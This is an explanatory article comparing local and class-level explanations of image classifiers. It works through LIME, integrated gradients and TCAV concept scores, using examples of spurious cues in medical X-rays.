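# Local and global explanations of classifiers, and how class-level concept scores reveal ill-learned concepts

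## What it means to explain one prediction or a whole class

Explainable machine learning is the study of how to present a model's behaviour in terms a person can understand. It is needed mostly where nobody can list in advance everything that would make a model unacceptable. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the example of a credit-scoring system. No one can list every confounding factor that might make the system discriminatory, so people instead seek explanations of its outputs and check whether the reasoning is sound. An explanation may cover a single output, such as the refusal of one loan, or a pattern across many outputs. Some methods measure how strongly a concept that people have a name for, such as "striped", pushes a model towards a class, such as "zebra". The best known is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV),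 introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). Auditors can use the resulting scores to look for concepts that a model has learned badly.

### The parts of a classifier

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A hypothetical classifier might grade pneumonia in chest X-rays as absent, mild or severe. Its developers train it on X-rays from two hospitals, adjusting its internal numbers until its grades mostly match the doctors' grades. Hospital A treats far sicker patients than hospital B, and its technicians place a small metal tag in the corner of each X-ray. Hospital B uses no tags. The trained classifier might base its grades on the state of the lungs, the tag, or both. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that a real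 neural network could pick up such a metal token.

Image classifiers are usually neural networks, which compute in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by learned weights, applies a non-linear transformation and passes the result on. The first list is the image's pixel values. The network that Zech and colleagues used took images of 224 by 224 pixels and had almost seven million adjustable numbers, so nobody could follow its arithmetic by eye.

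The numbers that a layer produces for one input are its activations. Kim and colleagues write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of layer $l$ on input $x$, and treat them as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The later layers turn this vector into one score per class, called a logit. If $h_{l,k}$ is the part of the network from layer $l$ to the logit of class $k$, that logit is $h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$. A last step converts the logits into probabilities. If the X-ray grader gives a film logits of 0.5 for "absent", 1 for "mild" and 3 for "severe", the standard conversion makes "severe" about 82% likely.

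The gradient of the "severe" logit with respect to a layer's activations lists, for each activation, the rate at which the logit changes as that activation increases. If an activation's entry is 2, adding 0.01 to the activation adds about 0.02 to the logit. One can also take the gradient with respect to the pixels. Either gradient describes the effect of small changes around one particular input, and another film will generally have a different gradient.

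### One case, one class, the whole model

A local explanation describes why a model gave a particular output for one input, while a global explanation describes how it behaves over many inputs. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) gives the clinical example of explaining why one patient received a diagnosis versus why a set of patients receives it in general. The most familiar local explanation of an image classifier is the attribution map, or saliency map, which scores every pixel for its part in one prediction. A bright patch over the tag in the corner of one X-ray would suggest that the tag mattered to that film's grade, but it would not show whether the tag mattered to the grades of the thousands of other severe films.

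A class-level explanation covers all the inputs of one class, so it is broader than an explanation of a single film and much narrower than an explanation of the whole model. For the X-ray grader, it might show whether the tag generally pushes severe cases towards the grade "severe". The result would hold only for that grade, since the tag might play no part in how the model separates mild cases from healthy lungs.

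In the TCAV literature, Kim and colleagues call an explanation global if it is true for most data points in a class, and local if it is true for one data point and its neighbours. *ProToMEx* (2026), which presents a newer explanation method, uses the terms the same way. Other papers use "global" more broadly. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) uses it to mean a model's overall decision logic. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) uses it for behaviour across an entire dataset or patient population, but still lists TCAV among the global methods.

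Explanations of groups of inputs are the hardest to classify as local or global. An earlier edition of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, in the chapter *Scope of Interpretability*, classed the explanation of a group of predictions as "local". The current chapter, *Methods Overview*, calls global methods applied to a subset of the data "group-wise" or "regional". *ReasonX* (2026) has a separate middle level, the group explanation, for sub-populations of similar cases that receive the same prediction. The same class-level result could therefore be called a local, regional or group explanation. The choice of name doesn't affect the measurement, but a reader who sees the phrase "a global explanation of the classifier" needs to check which inputs it covers.

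An explanation's scope is also independent of its vocabulary, so an explanation in terms of concepts can be local or global. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) illustrates this with a classifier whose last step is a weighted sum of concept values. The weight on "tag" in the sum for "severe" is the same for every film and expresses the tag's global importance for that class. The tag's local importance is its influence on the grade of one film.

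### Concepts and pixels

In this field, a concept is a property that people can name and show with examples, such as "striped", "curly" or "contains a hospital tag". It can be a colour, an object, a texture or something more abstract. Kim and colleagues define each concept by a set of example inputs. These can come from outside the model's training data, and the concept does not have to be one of the classes the model predicts.

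Definitions of "concept" vary in a way that matters to an auditor. The review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) uses the word by default for any notion that natural language can describe, but it also quotes a definition that counts only features important to the model's decisions. Under that stricter definition, "hospital tag" would become a concept only once someone had shown that the model relies on it, which is what an audit is meant to find out. The broader definition lets an auditor treat "hospital tag" as a concept and then test whether the model relies on it. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) does not define the word precisely, but requires that a concept's examples be meaningful on their own, mean much the same to different people, and resemble one another more than they resemble examples of other concepts.

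One reason to explain a classifier with concepts is that a single pixel rarely means anything to a person. The same pixel position may also show the tag in one film and a shoulder in the next, so, as Schrouff and colleagues point out, simply averaging attribution maps does not show what matters for a class. Kim and colleagues describe an interpretation as a mapping from the model's space, whose axes are pixels and activations, to a space whose axes are concepts people think in, such as "striped" or "red".

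Some evidence suggests that people interpret pixel maps poorly. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, then tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each had relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty crowd workers used attribution maps to rate how important the picture and the caption had been to the model. Their ratings put the two in the right order 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. This is evidence against the two mapping methods in the study, but weaker evidence for concept scores, because the workers never had to interpret them.

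Explaining a classifier with concepts requires someone to collect examples of each concept, and Li notes in *Detecting Concepts* that an abstract concept such as "happiness" requires more examples than a concrete one. This method also tests only the concepts that someone thought to list, whereas a pixel map can highlight a tag in the image that no one had suspected.

### Spurious and ill-learned concepts

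A spurious concept predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, give the example of a highway in the background of car pictures. The highway is correlated with the label "car" in the dataset, but only the body of the car remains a useful cue when the scene changes. Medical data contain many spurious cues. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) cites models that predicted atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, from the cables of a heart monitor. The cue can also be a color. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows tissue images with a pink cast from one hospital and a more purple cast from another.

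*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is spurious, which depends on the data and the task, from whether a model uses it. A correlation can be present in the data without the model using it. Being able to decode the hospital from a model's activations does not establish that the hospital affects the diagnosis. An X-ray grader's activations might encode the hospital tag while its grades are still based on the lungs.

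An ill-learned concept, by contrast, is a fault in the model. Li uses the term for a concept that a model has learned to weight inappropriately, which can happen in three ways.

- **The model uses the concept when it is irrelevant.** Kim and colleagues found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used image network, although its developers had not trained it on gender as a category. An apron is an apron whoever wears it.
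- **The model gives a relevant concept the wrong weight.** The same researchers examined a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. One type of aneurysm, which doctors associate with a higher grade, had a relatively high score for grade 1. The model also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the doctor whom the researchers consulted wanted to tell it to give those aneurysms less importance at grade 1.
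- **The model ignores the concept when it is relevant.** Zech and colleagues warn of this in the detection of pneumothorax, air around a collapsed lung. Many of the positive films in one large dataset show the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment, so a network may learn to detect the tube and overlook the subtler signs of the collapse. In an emergency department, where patients have no tube yet, it could then miss the condition. They present this as a risk and did not demonstrate it in a particular model.

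The chest tube example also shows that the faults can occur together, since a model that relies on an easy cue has less need to learn a hard one. To identify any of the three, someone has to judge what the task properly involves, and for the aneurysms this took a specialist.

### Why test accuracy can miss the fault

Developers usually judge a classifier by training it on part of their labelled data and counting its correct answers on the rest. This guards against a model that has memorised its training examples. It does little to detect reliance on a spurious concept, because the test data come from the same sources and contain the same correlation.

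Suppose the X-ray grader only has to decide whether a case is severe, and its test set holds 500 films from each hospital. At hospital A, 90% of the films are severe, and at hospital B, 10% are. If only hospital A's films have tags, a classifier that calls all tagged films severe and all others not severe gets 450 right at each hospital, so its accuracy is 90%. A classifier that relies on the lungs and is wrong 10% of the time has the same accuracy, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. If hospital B then adopts the same tags, the first classifier will call all of hospital B's films severe, and only 10% of those predictions will be correct.

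Zech and colleagues measured a similar effect on real X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia ranks above one without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the combined test set, ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, and a network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931. The network's AUC was lower on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone (0.805) and the NIH X-rays alone (0.733), since knowing the hospital doesn't help when all the X-rays come from the same one. On X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, it reached 0.815.

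The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 of those films showed pneumonia, and the hospitals also differed in patients and labelling. A second experiment isolates the cause better. The researchers drew training sets of equal size and equal overall prevalence, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. With 5% prevalence at each, the network scored 0.739 on held-back films and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, which created a strong spurious correlation between hospital and pneumonia, the score on held-back films rose to 0.899 while the Indiana score fell to 0.641.

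Testing at another hospital is therefore an improvement, though it can fail in the same way if the spurious concept is also correlated with the class there. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. They did not attribute all of the remaining half to signs of disease, because networks could also detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in the outside images. Either of these could raise the score there if it was correlated with COVID-19 in both places.

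## Choosing between a local and a class-level explanation

The choice between a local and a class-level explanation depends on who will use it. A patient whose film the X-ray grader has called "severe" wants that grade explained, and an account of severe films in general may not apply to it. An auditor deciding whether a hospital should use the grader wants to know what it relies on across thousands of films, most of which no auditor will look at. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) similarly distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. They add that a feature can matter a lot to a model overall but very little in a particular prediction, or the reverse.

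### The legal right to an explanation

In the European Union, the legal right to an explanation concerns the individual decision. An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, had automatically rated the customer's credit as too weak. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles such a person to learn which of their personal data were used in the decision and how, and that sending them the algorithm is not enough. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

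Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III. People can invoke it when a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but that year the European Union postponed the rules that define "high-risk" for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. While the delay was still a proposal, the Council of the EU explained that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so the new right probably has little practical effect before then.

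A class-level score alone would not explain an individual decision. An applicant who learns that a short credit history usually counts against people still doesn't know whether it counted against their own application.

### Explaining one prediction

The simplest attribution map uses the gradient of a class's logit with respect to the pixels. This map can miss a feature that matters if the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map assigns the feature zero attribution, even though raising it from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1.

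Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way. The score of feature $i$ is that average multiplied by the distance the feature has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

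In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the feature's score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all the features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. If the X-ray grader gives a film an 82% probability of "severe" and a black image 2%, the pixel scores sum to 0.80. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input were enough.

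The scores depend on the baseline. A black pixel matches a black baseline, so it scores zero however the network uses it. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where the air around a collapsed lung appears dark. The scores also depend on the path from the baseline to the input, and the straight path is only one choice. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. An older method, which averages over the orders in which the features could be switched on, gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They and later researchers have proved that the straight path is the only one that satisfies certain sets of axioms, but according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), each of these proofs fixes the path and the class of permitted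 methods in advance.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no gradients, only the ability to run the model. Ribeiro and colleagues divide an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They make many copies of the image, grey out a random selection of patches in each, and record the model's output for every copy. They then fit a simple weighted sum, $g$, that predicts the output from the patches still visible. The fit minimises

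$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the model's output for copy $z$ and $z'$ lists which patches are visible (1) or grey (0). The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, which is what makes the explanation local. A cap on the number of patches with non-zero weights keeps it short. If greying out the hospital tag typically cuts the probability of "severe" by 0.35, and greying out a patch of lung cuts it by 0.05, the tag gets a weight of about 0.35 and the lung patch about 0.05.

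LIME attributes a prediction to patches of the image, so it can't find a cause that isn't located in particular patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", where no single patch is responsible. LIME would presumably also miss the effect of a pink cast over a whole tissue image.

Explanations of a few single cases can expose a fault in the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then showed them the same ten with LIME explanations. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The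 study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change, but probably not most of it.

### Why pixel scores cannot simply be averaged

The students had ten photographs to judge. The attribution maps for a class of several thousand can't simply be averaged into one, because the same pixel position shows different things in different images. In *Less is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) had to match maps by the neurons involved instead of by position to group those that marked, for example, a white wing patch on birds facing different ways.

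Averaging the maps can even reverse the ranking of two cues. Suppose the hospital tag is the strongest cue in each of 100 severe films, scoring 1.0 against 0.4 for a patch of lung. If the technicians put the tag in each of the four corners equally often, every corner averages 0.25. The lung patch is always in the middle of the film, so it averages 0.4. The lung would rank above the tag in the averaged map, although the tag scored higher in every film.

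Adding up scores makes more sense where a feature keeps its meaning from one case to the next, as a word does in a collection of texts. Ribeiro and colleagues took advantage of this in SP-LIME (the letters stand for "submodular pick"), which selects a few representative cases for a person to read. It starts by computing a LIME explanation for every case. These go into a table $W$ with one row per case and one column per feature, where $W_{ij}$ is the size of feature $j$'s weight in case $i$, ignoring its sign. The overall importance of a feature is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$. SP-LIME then looks for the set of cases $V$, no larger than the reader has time for, with the greatest coverage:

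$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\right] I_j$$

Coverage is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one selected explanation. Each feature counts only once, however many selected cases contain it, so near-duplicates add nothing. In the following made-up example of five newsgroup posts, every listed word has a weight of 1.

| Post | Words in its explanation |
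|---|---|
| A | "posting", "host" |
| B | "posting", "host" |
| C | "posting", "God" |
| D | "church" |
| E | "church" |

"Posting" appears in three explanations and has an importance of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. "Host" and "church" have 1.41 each, and "God" has 1. To choose two posts, SP-LIME would start with A, which covers a total importance of 3.15 (B ties with it). B would then add nothing, C would add 1 and D would add 1.41, so SP-LIME picks D. Picking one post at a time guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage, though it does not always find the best set.

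"Posting" is a real example of a spurious cue. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-back posts. The word was in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. They then trained another classifier after removing many such words by hand, and compared the two on websites about religion:

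| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back posts | Accuracy on websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

In one experiment, researchers showed crowd workers, 100 in each condition, explanations for at most six documents and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. Choosing by the usual test accuracy would have led to the worse classifier. Workers who saw cases selected by SP-LIME chose correctly more often than workers who saw randomly selected ones. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) reports that 75% chose correctly with random selection.

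SP-LIME has drawbacks for an auditor of image classifiers. It requires a LIME explanation of every case, and in 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network. They also left open how to select cases for images, because a superpixel in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, though they suggested comparing patches by something like their colours. Because SP-LIME favours common features, it may never show the reader a rare fault. In the example above, a reader of A and D would not learn that the model also uses "God". A handful of selected cases also gives no estimate of how often the model relies on a cue.

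### What a class score hides

A class-level concept score estimates a concept's effect across a class, but doesn't show how the effect varies between individual cases. The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's inputs for which a small step towards the concept raises the class's output. Suppose the class "severe" contains 100 films, and a step towards the concept "fluid in the lung" raises the "severe" logit for 80 of them and lowers it for 20. The score is 0.8, and a reader would reasonably conclude that fluid generally pushes the model towards "severe".

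The other 20 films might be unrelated exceptions, or they might be all the films in the class that came from a portable scanner, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to leave their beds. In the second case, the score is 1.0 for the ordinary films and 0 for the portable ones, and the model counts a sign of illness as evidence against illness in some of the sickest patients. The overall score is 0.8 either way. Computing separate scores for portable and ordinary films would reveal the difference, but only if someone thought to divide them that way.

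In a user study, Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". People who saw no explanation were right 69% of the time, and people who saw only class-level concept scores were right 65% of the time. A third group saw the class-level scores and also concept scores for each image, which the researchers computed with their own method, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity. This group was right 82% of the time.

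As the researchers acknowledge, the task favoured local explanations because every question was about one image and many images were borderline cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey. No group saw local scores alone, so the study can't show whether the class-level scores contributed to the 82%. Some participants did report using the class-level scores to decide how much weight to give each local score.

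### The caption experiment

The caption experiment by Kim and colleagues is the most direct comparison of local and class-level explanations for questions about a whole class. They wanted networks whose real reliance on a cue was roughly known in advance. They used captioned pictures from three classes (zebra, cab and cucumber), such as a picture of a cab with the word "cab" along the bottom. A noise level, such as 30%, set the chance that a random word replaced the correct caption. At 0% the caption always matched the picture, and at 100% it carried no reliable information about the class.

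The researchers trained four networks, each at a different noise level. They inferred that a network had relied on the picture if its accuracy stayed high on images without captions, and on the caption if its accuracy fell.

Accuracy without captions is only an approximate ground truth, as the paper itself notes. High accuracy shows that a network can classify without captions, but the network may still have relied on them when they were present, because it could have learned both cues.

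They then computed TCAV scores for two concepts per class. The examples for the picture concept were images of the class. For the caption concept, they randomly shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, so that only the caption was recognisable.

For cabs, accuracy on caption-free images indicated that all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, whatever the noise level, and the TCAV score for the picture was also high. Cucumbers were a harder test because some networks relied more on the caption and others on the picture. Accuracy on caption-free cucumbers rose with the noise level, as expected if unreliable captions force a network to learn from the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture rose with it. The class score therefore followed a change in what the networks had learned, which is better evidence for TCAV than a high score for a single network. However,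 the comparison is based on plots for two classes and four networks, without a numerical measure of agreement.

Kim and colleagues then had their 50 crowd workers judge the networks using two kinds of attribution map, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and map type. In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the model on ten-point scales.

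These ratings were right only 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or picked the wrong one. For cabs, they judged the caption more important in the network trained at 0% noise and saw no clear difference in the network trained at 100% noise, although the picture mattered more in both. Whenever workers reached the right answer with one kind of map, they failed to with the other, so an auditor could not have told which map to believe.

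The test was limited to two types of map and two of the four networks, those at 0% and 100% noise, and the researchers were comparing an established technique with a new one of their own. The workers also had to judge the model from four maps at a time, so the 52% reflects the difficulty of generalising from a few cases as well as any fault in the maps.

Of the 27 students, 25 spotted the snow, while these workers did little better than guess. This gap is less surprising given that the students had machine learning training and only had to name a cue the model might be using, whereas the workers had to decide which of two visible cues mattered more. Together, the two studies suggest that local explanations are better for identifying a cue the model might be using than for measuring how much that cue influences a class.

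### Using the two together

A sensible rule is to use class scores to test a hypothesis and local explanations to find the cases that depart from it. The hypothesis might come from a doctor, from knowledge of how the hospital collected its data, or from a few attribution maps that all highlight the tag. An auditor who suspects the tag would compute its score for the class "severe". If the score is high and passes the necessary checks, the suspicion applies to the class as a whole, not just to the films that prompted it.

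Computing the score also produces a conceptual sensitivity for every film, so the auditor can list the films in which the tag has the opposite effect. These are the films to examine with LIME or integrated gradients. A local concept score can help too. In individual zebra photographs that Schrouff and colleagues picked by hand as illustrations, stripes contributed less and "horse" contributed more when the animal was far from the camera.

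Averaging local concept scores is no substitute for the class-level test. *CAVLI*, by Shukla, Bharati and Turk, combines LIME with TCAV to score how much the image patches that matter to one prediction overlap with those linked to a concept. For the zebra class in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the mean of these scores over 100 images was higher for grassland (0.26) than for stripes (0.17), whereas the TCAV score was higher for stripes (0.78) than for grassland (0.62). The two methods measure different things, so an auditor who switches between them partway through an audit may mistake a change of method for a fact about the model.

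If the exceptional films share a property, such as being taken with a portable scanner, that suggests a new hypothesis, which needs its own class-level test. The auditor should run that test on different films, because any 20 films are likely to have something in common by chance.

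## Computing a class-level concept score

An auditor can use TCAV to test whether the hospital tag generally pushes films towards the grade "severe". The auditor finds a direction in one layer's activations that represents the tag, then measures how the "severe" output changes along that direction. This requires access to the network's activations and gradients, but no retraining or modification.

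### From example images to a direction

The auditor starts with a concept set of images $P_C$ that show the concept and counterexamples $N$ that don't. For the tag, these might be 60 films with a tag and 60 without. For a concept such as "striped", Kim and colleagues suggest random photographs as counterexamples.

The auditor runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer $l$ and records the activations $f_l(x)$ of each image $x$. In many image networks a layer's output is a stack of grids, so the auditor joins all the numbers into one vector. For the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, this vector contains 100,352 numbers per image (Schmalwasser, Penzel et al., *FastCAV*, 2025).

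The next step is to train a linear classifier, a far simpler model than the network, to tell the two sets of vectors apart. It learns a weight vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that $w \cdot f_l(x) + b$ is positive for images with the concept and negative for the others, as far as possible. The points where this sum is zero form a flat boundary. The vector $w$ is at right angles to the boundary and points to the concept's side. Dividing it by its own length gives the concept activation vector (CAV):

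$$v_C^l = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If a layer had only two activations and the classifier learned the weights (3, 4), dividing them by their length, 5, would give the CAV (0.6, 0.8). The original software uses a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two sets. Logistic regression is also common, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025).

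### Conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score

The linear classifier never sees the network's output, so the CAV alone contains no information about the class. The link to the class is the conceptual sensitivity, the rate at which the logit of class $k$ changes as one input's activations move along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l\bigr) - h_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\bigl(f_l(x)\bigr) \cdot v_C^l$$

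Here $h_{l,k}$ is the part of the network from layer $l$ to the logit of class $k$, $\epsilon$ is the size of the step, and $\nabla h_{l,k}$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer's activations. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With the CAV (0.6, 0.8), five severe films might give these sensitivities:

| Film | Gradient of the "severe" logit | Calculation | Sensitivity |
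|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.4 | 0.7 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 | 0.4 |
| E | (−0.5, 0.1) | −0.3 + 0.08 | −0.22 |

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's inputs with a positive sensitivity. If $X_k$ is the set of all inputs labelled $k$, $|X_k|$ is the number of inputs in it, and $n^+$ is the number of those whose sensitivity is above zero, then

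$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{n^+}{|X_k|}$$

Three of the five films have positive sensitivities, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. Only the signs matter, so film D would count the same if its sensitivity were 0.004. Schrouff and colleagues explain that the sizes of sensitivities are hard to combine because they have no fixed scale. Counting signs avoids this problem.

The result can change with the choice of inputs in $X_k$ and the choice of output to differentiate. Kim and colleagues include every input with the label, whereas Schrouff and colleagues, when comparing explanation methods, kept only those the model had classified correctly, so that the model's mistakes would not look like faults in the method. Kim and colleagues differentiate the logit, but some later descriptions use the predicted probability, and the two derivatives can have opposite signs. For example, a step towards the tag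 might raise the "severe" logit a little and the "mild" logit a lot, in which case the probability of "severe" could fall.

### Choosing the concept set

In an early test, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 images per concept to examine what a network associated with dumbbells. They collected the images with a search engine, and "arms" scored higher than the other concepts they tried. The result was plausible because earlier researchers had generated a picture to activate a network's dumbbell neuron, and the picture showed an arm holding the dumbbell.

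Later work tends to use more images. Schmalwasser and colleagues varied the size of both sets together in three networks and measured how accurately the resulting CAVs distinguished concept images from random ones. Accuracy stayed high with more than 60 images, so they recommend at least 60 per concept. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the Captum library of explanation tools, uses 120 for each texture. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* warns that TCAV is also highly sensitive to the quality and diversity of the examples.

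The choice of counterexamples affects what the direction means. With random photographs, the CAV for "striped" contrasts stripes with everything else. Kim and colleagues also describe a relative CAV, whose classifier separates one named concept from one or more others, such as striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. They suggest it for related concepts such as brown hair and black hair, whose ordinary CAVs overlap, presumably because both partly represent hair. Comparing the concepts directly removes much of what they share.

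Unlike ordinary scores, the relative scores of two concepts compared with each other cannot both be high, even if the network relies heavily on both. Swapping the concepts reverses the vector, so if brown hair scores 0.9 against black hair, black hair scores 0.1 against brown. Many of the best-known TCAV results are relative scores, including those for "female" in the class "apron" and for aneurysms in the eye disease model. These results show that a concept mattered more than the alternatives in the same comparison.

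Some papers still use relative scores to rank concepts. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026), which explains models that predict where species live, ranks landscape concepts by how often each beats each of the others. *ConEx* (2026) routinely takes its counterexamples from the images of other concepts.

For the hospital tag, random films from the training data would be poor counterexamples, because many of them have the tag too. The untagged films all come from hospital B, so the classifier might learn to separate the hospitals. A better choice would be copies of the tagged films in which the auditor has painted out the tag.

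### Choosing the layer

Each layer has its own CAV and score. The linear classifier's accuracy on held-out images can help in choosing a layer. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for simple concepts such as colours were accurate throughout the network, while those for objects and people improved in the later layers. If the classifier does badly at a layer, there is little reason to trust the CAV from that layer.

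The score can also change from layer to layer. In the networks that Kim and colleagues tested, stripes influenced the class "zebra" in earlier layers, whereas the influence of a racial concept on "ping-pong ball" grew towards the output. They interpret scores near the output as reflecting a more direct influence on the prediction. However, *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that adjacent layers of one network often give inconsistent scores for the same concept.

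*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) analyses a special case, the layer just before the output. In many networks, including ResNet, only a weighted sum remains after this layer, $h_{l,k}(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$, where $a$ is the activation vector and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are fixed for class $k$. The gradient is then $w_k$ for every input, so every input has the same sensitivity, $w_k \cdot v_C^l$. With a single CAV, the TCAV score can only be 1 or 0. An auditor therefore needs an earlier layer to find the films in which the tag has the opposite effect.

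Testing this layer takes very little compute because one multiplication of vectors replaces a gradient calculation for every film. Aslam and colleagues propose it as a stand-in for the final five layers. They measured agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference between their scores, and found that it mostly stayed above 0.75 up to four layers back. But an agreement of 0.75 means the scores differ by 0.25 on average, so the shortcut seems good enough for screening a long list of concepts but less suitable for settling a dispute about a single concept.

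An auditor could choose among several layers and report only the one with the most striking score. To avoid this, the auditor can pick the layers before seeing any scores, or report the scores for all the layers.

### The significance test

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. In a layer with 100,352 activations, a flat boundary can almost always separate 120 images perfectly, whatever they show. Kim and colleagues therefore added a statistical test. They train the CAV many times, typically 500, using the same concept images but different random counterexamples, and compute a TCAV score each time. If the concept is meaningful, the scores should be consistent.

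According to their paper, a two-sided t-test then compares the average score with 0.5, the value to expect if the direction raises the logit as often as it lowers it:

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the average of the $n$ scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. The p-value is the probability of a $t$ at least this far from zero if the true average were 0.5. In one network, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras at one layer, and the test correctly rejected it.

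The released code instead compares the concept's scores with scores from random CAVs. Schrouff and colleagues noticed the discrepancy, consulted the authors and followed the code. A random CAV comes from training the classifier with random images in place of the concept images. If both sets come from the same pool, random scores should also average about 0.5, because swapping the sets reverses the vector. The important difference is that the code's comparison accounts for how widely the random scores vary.

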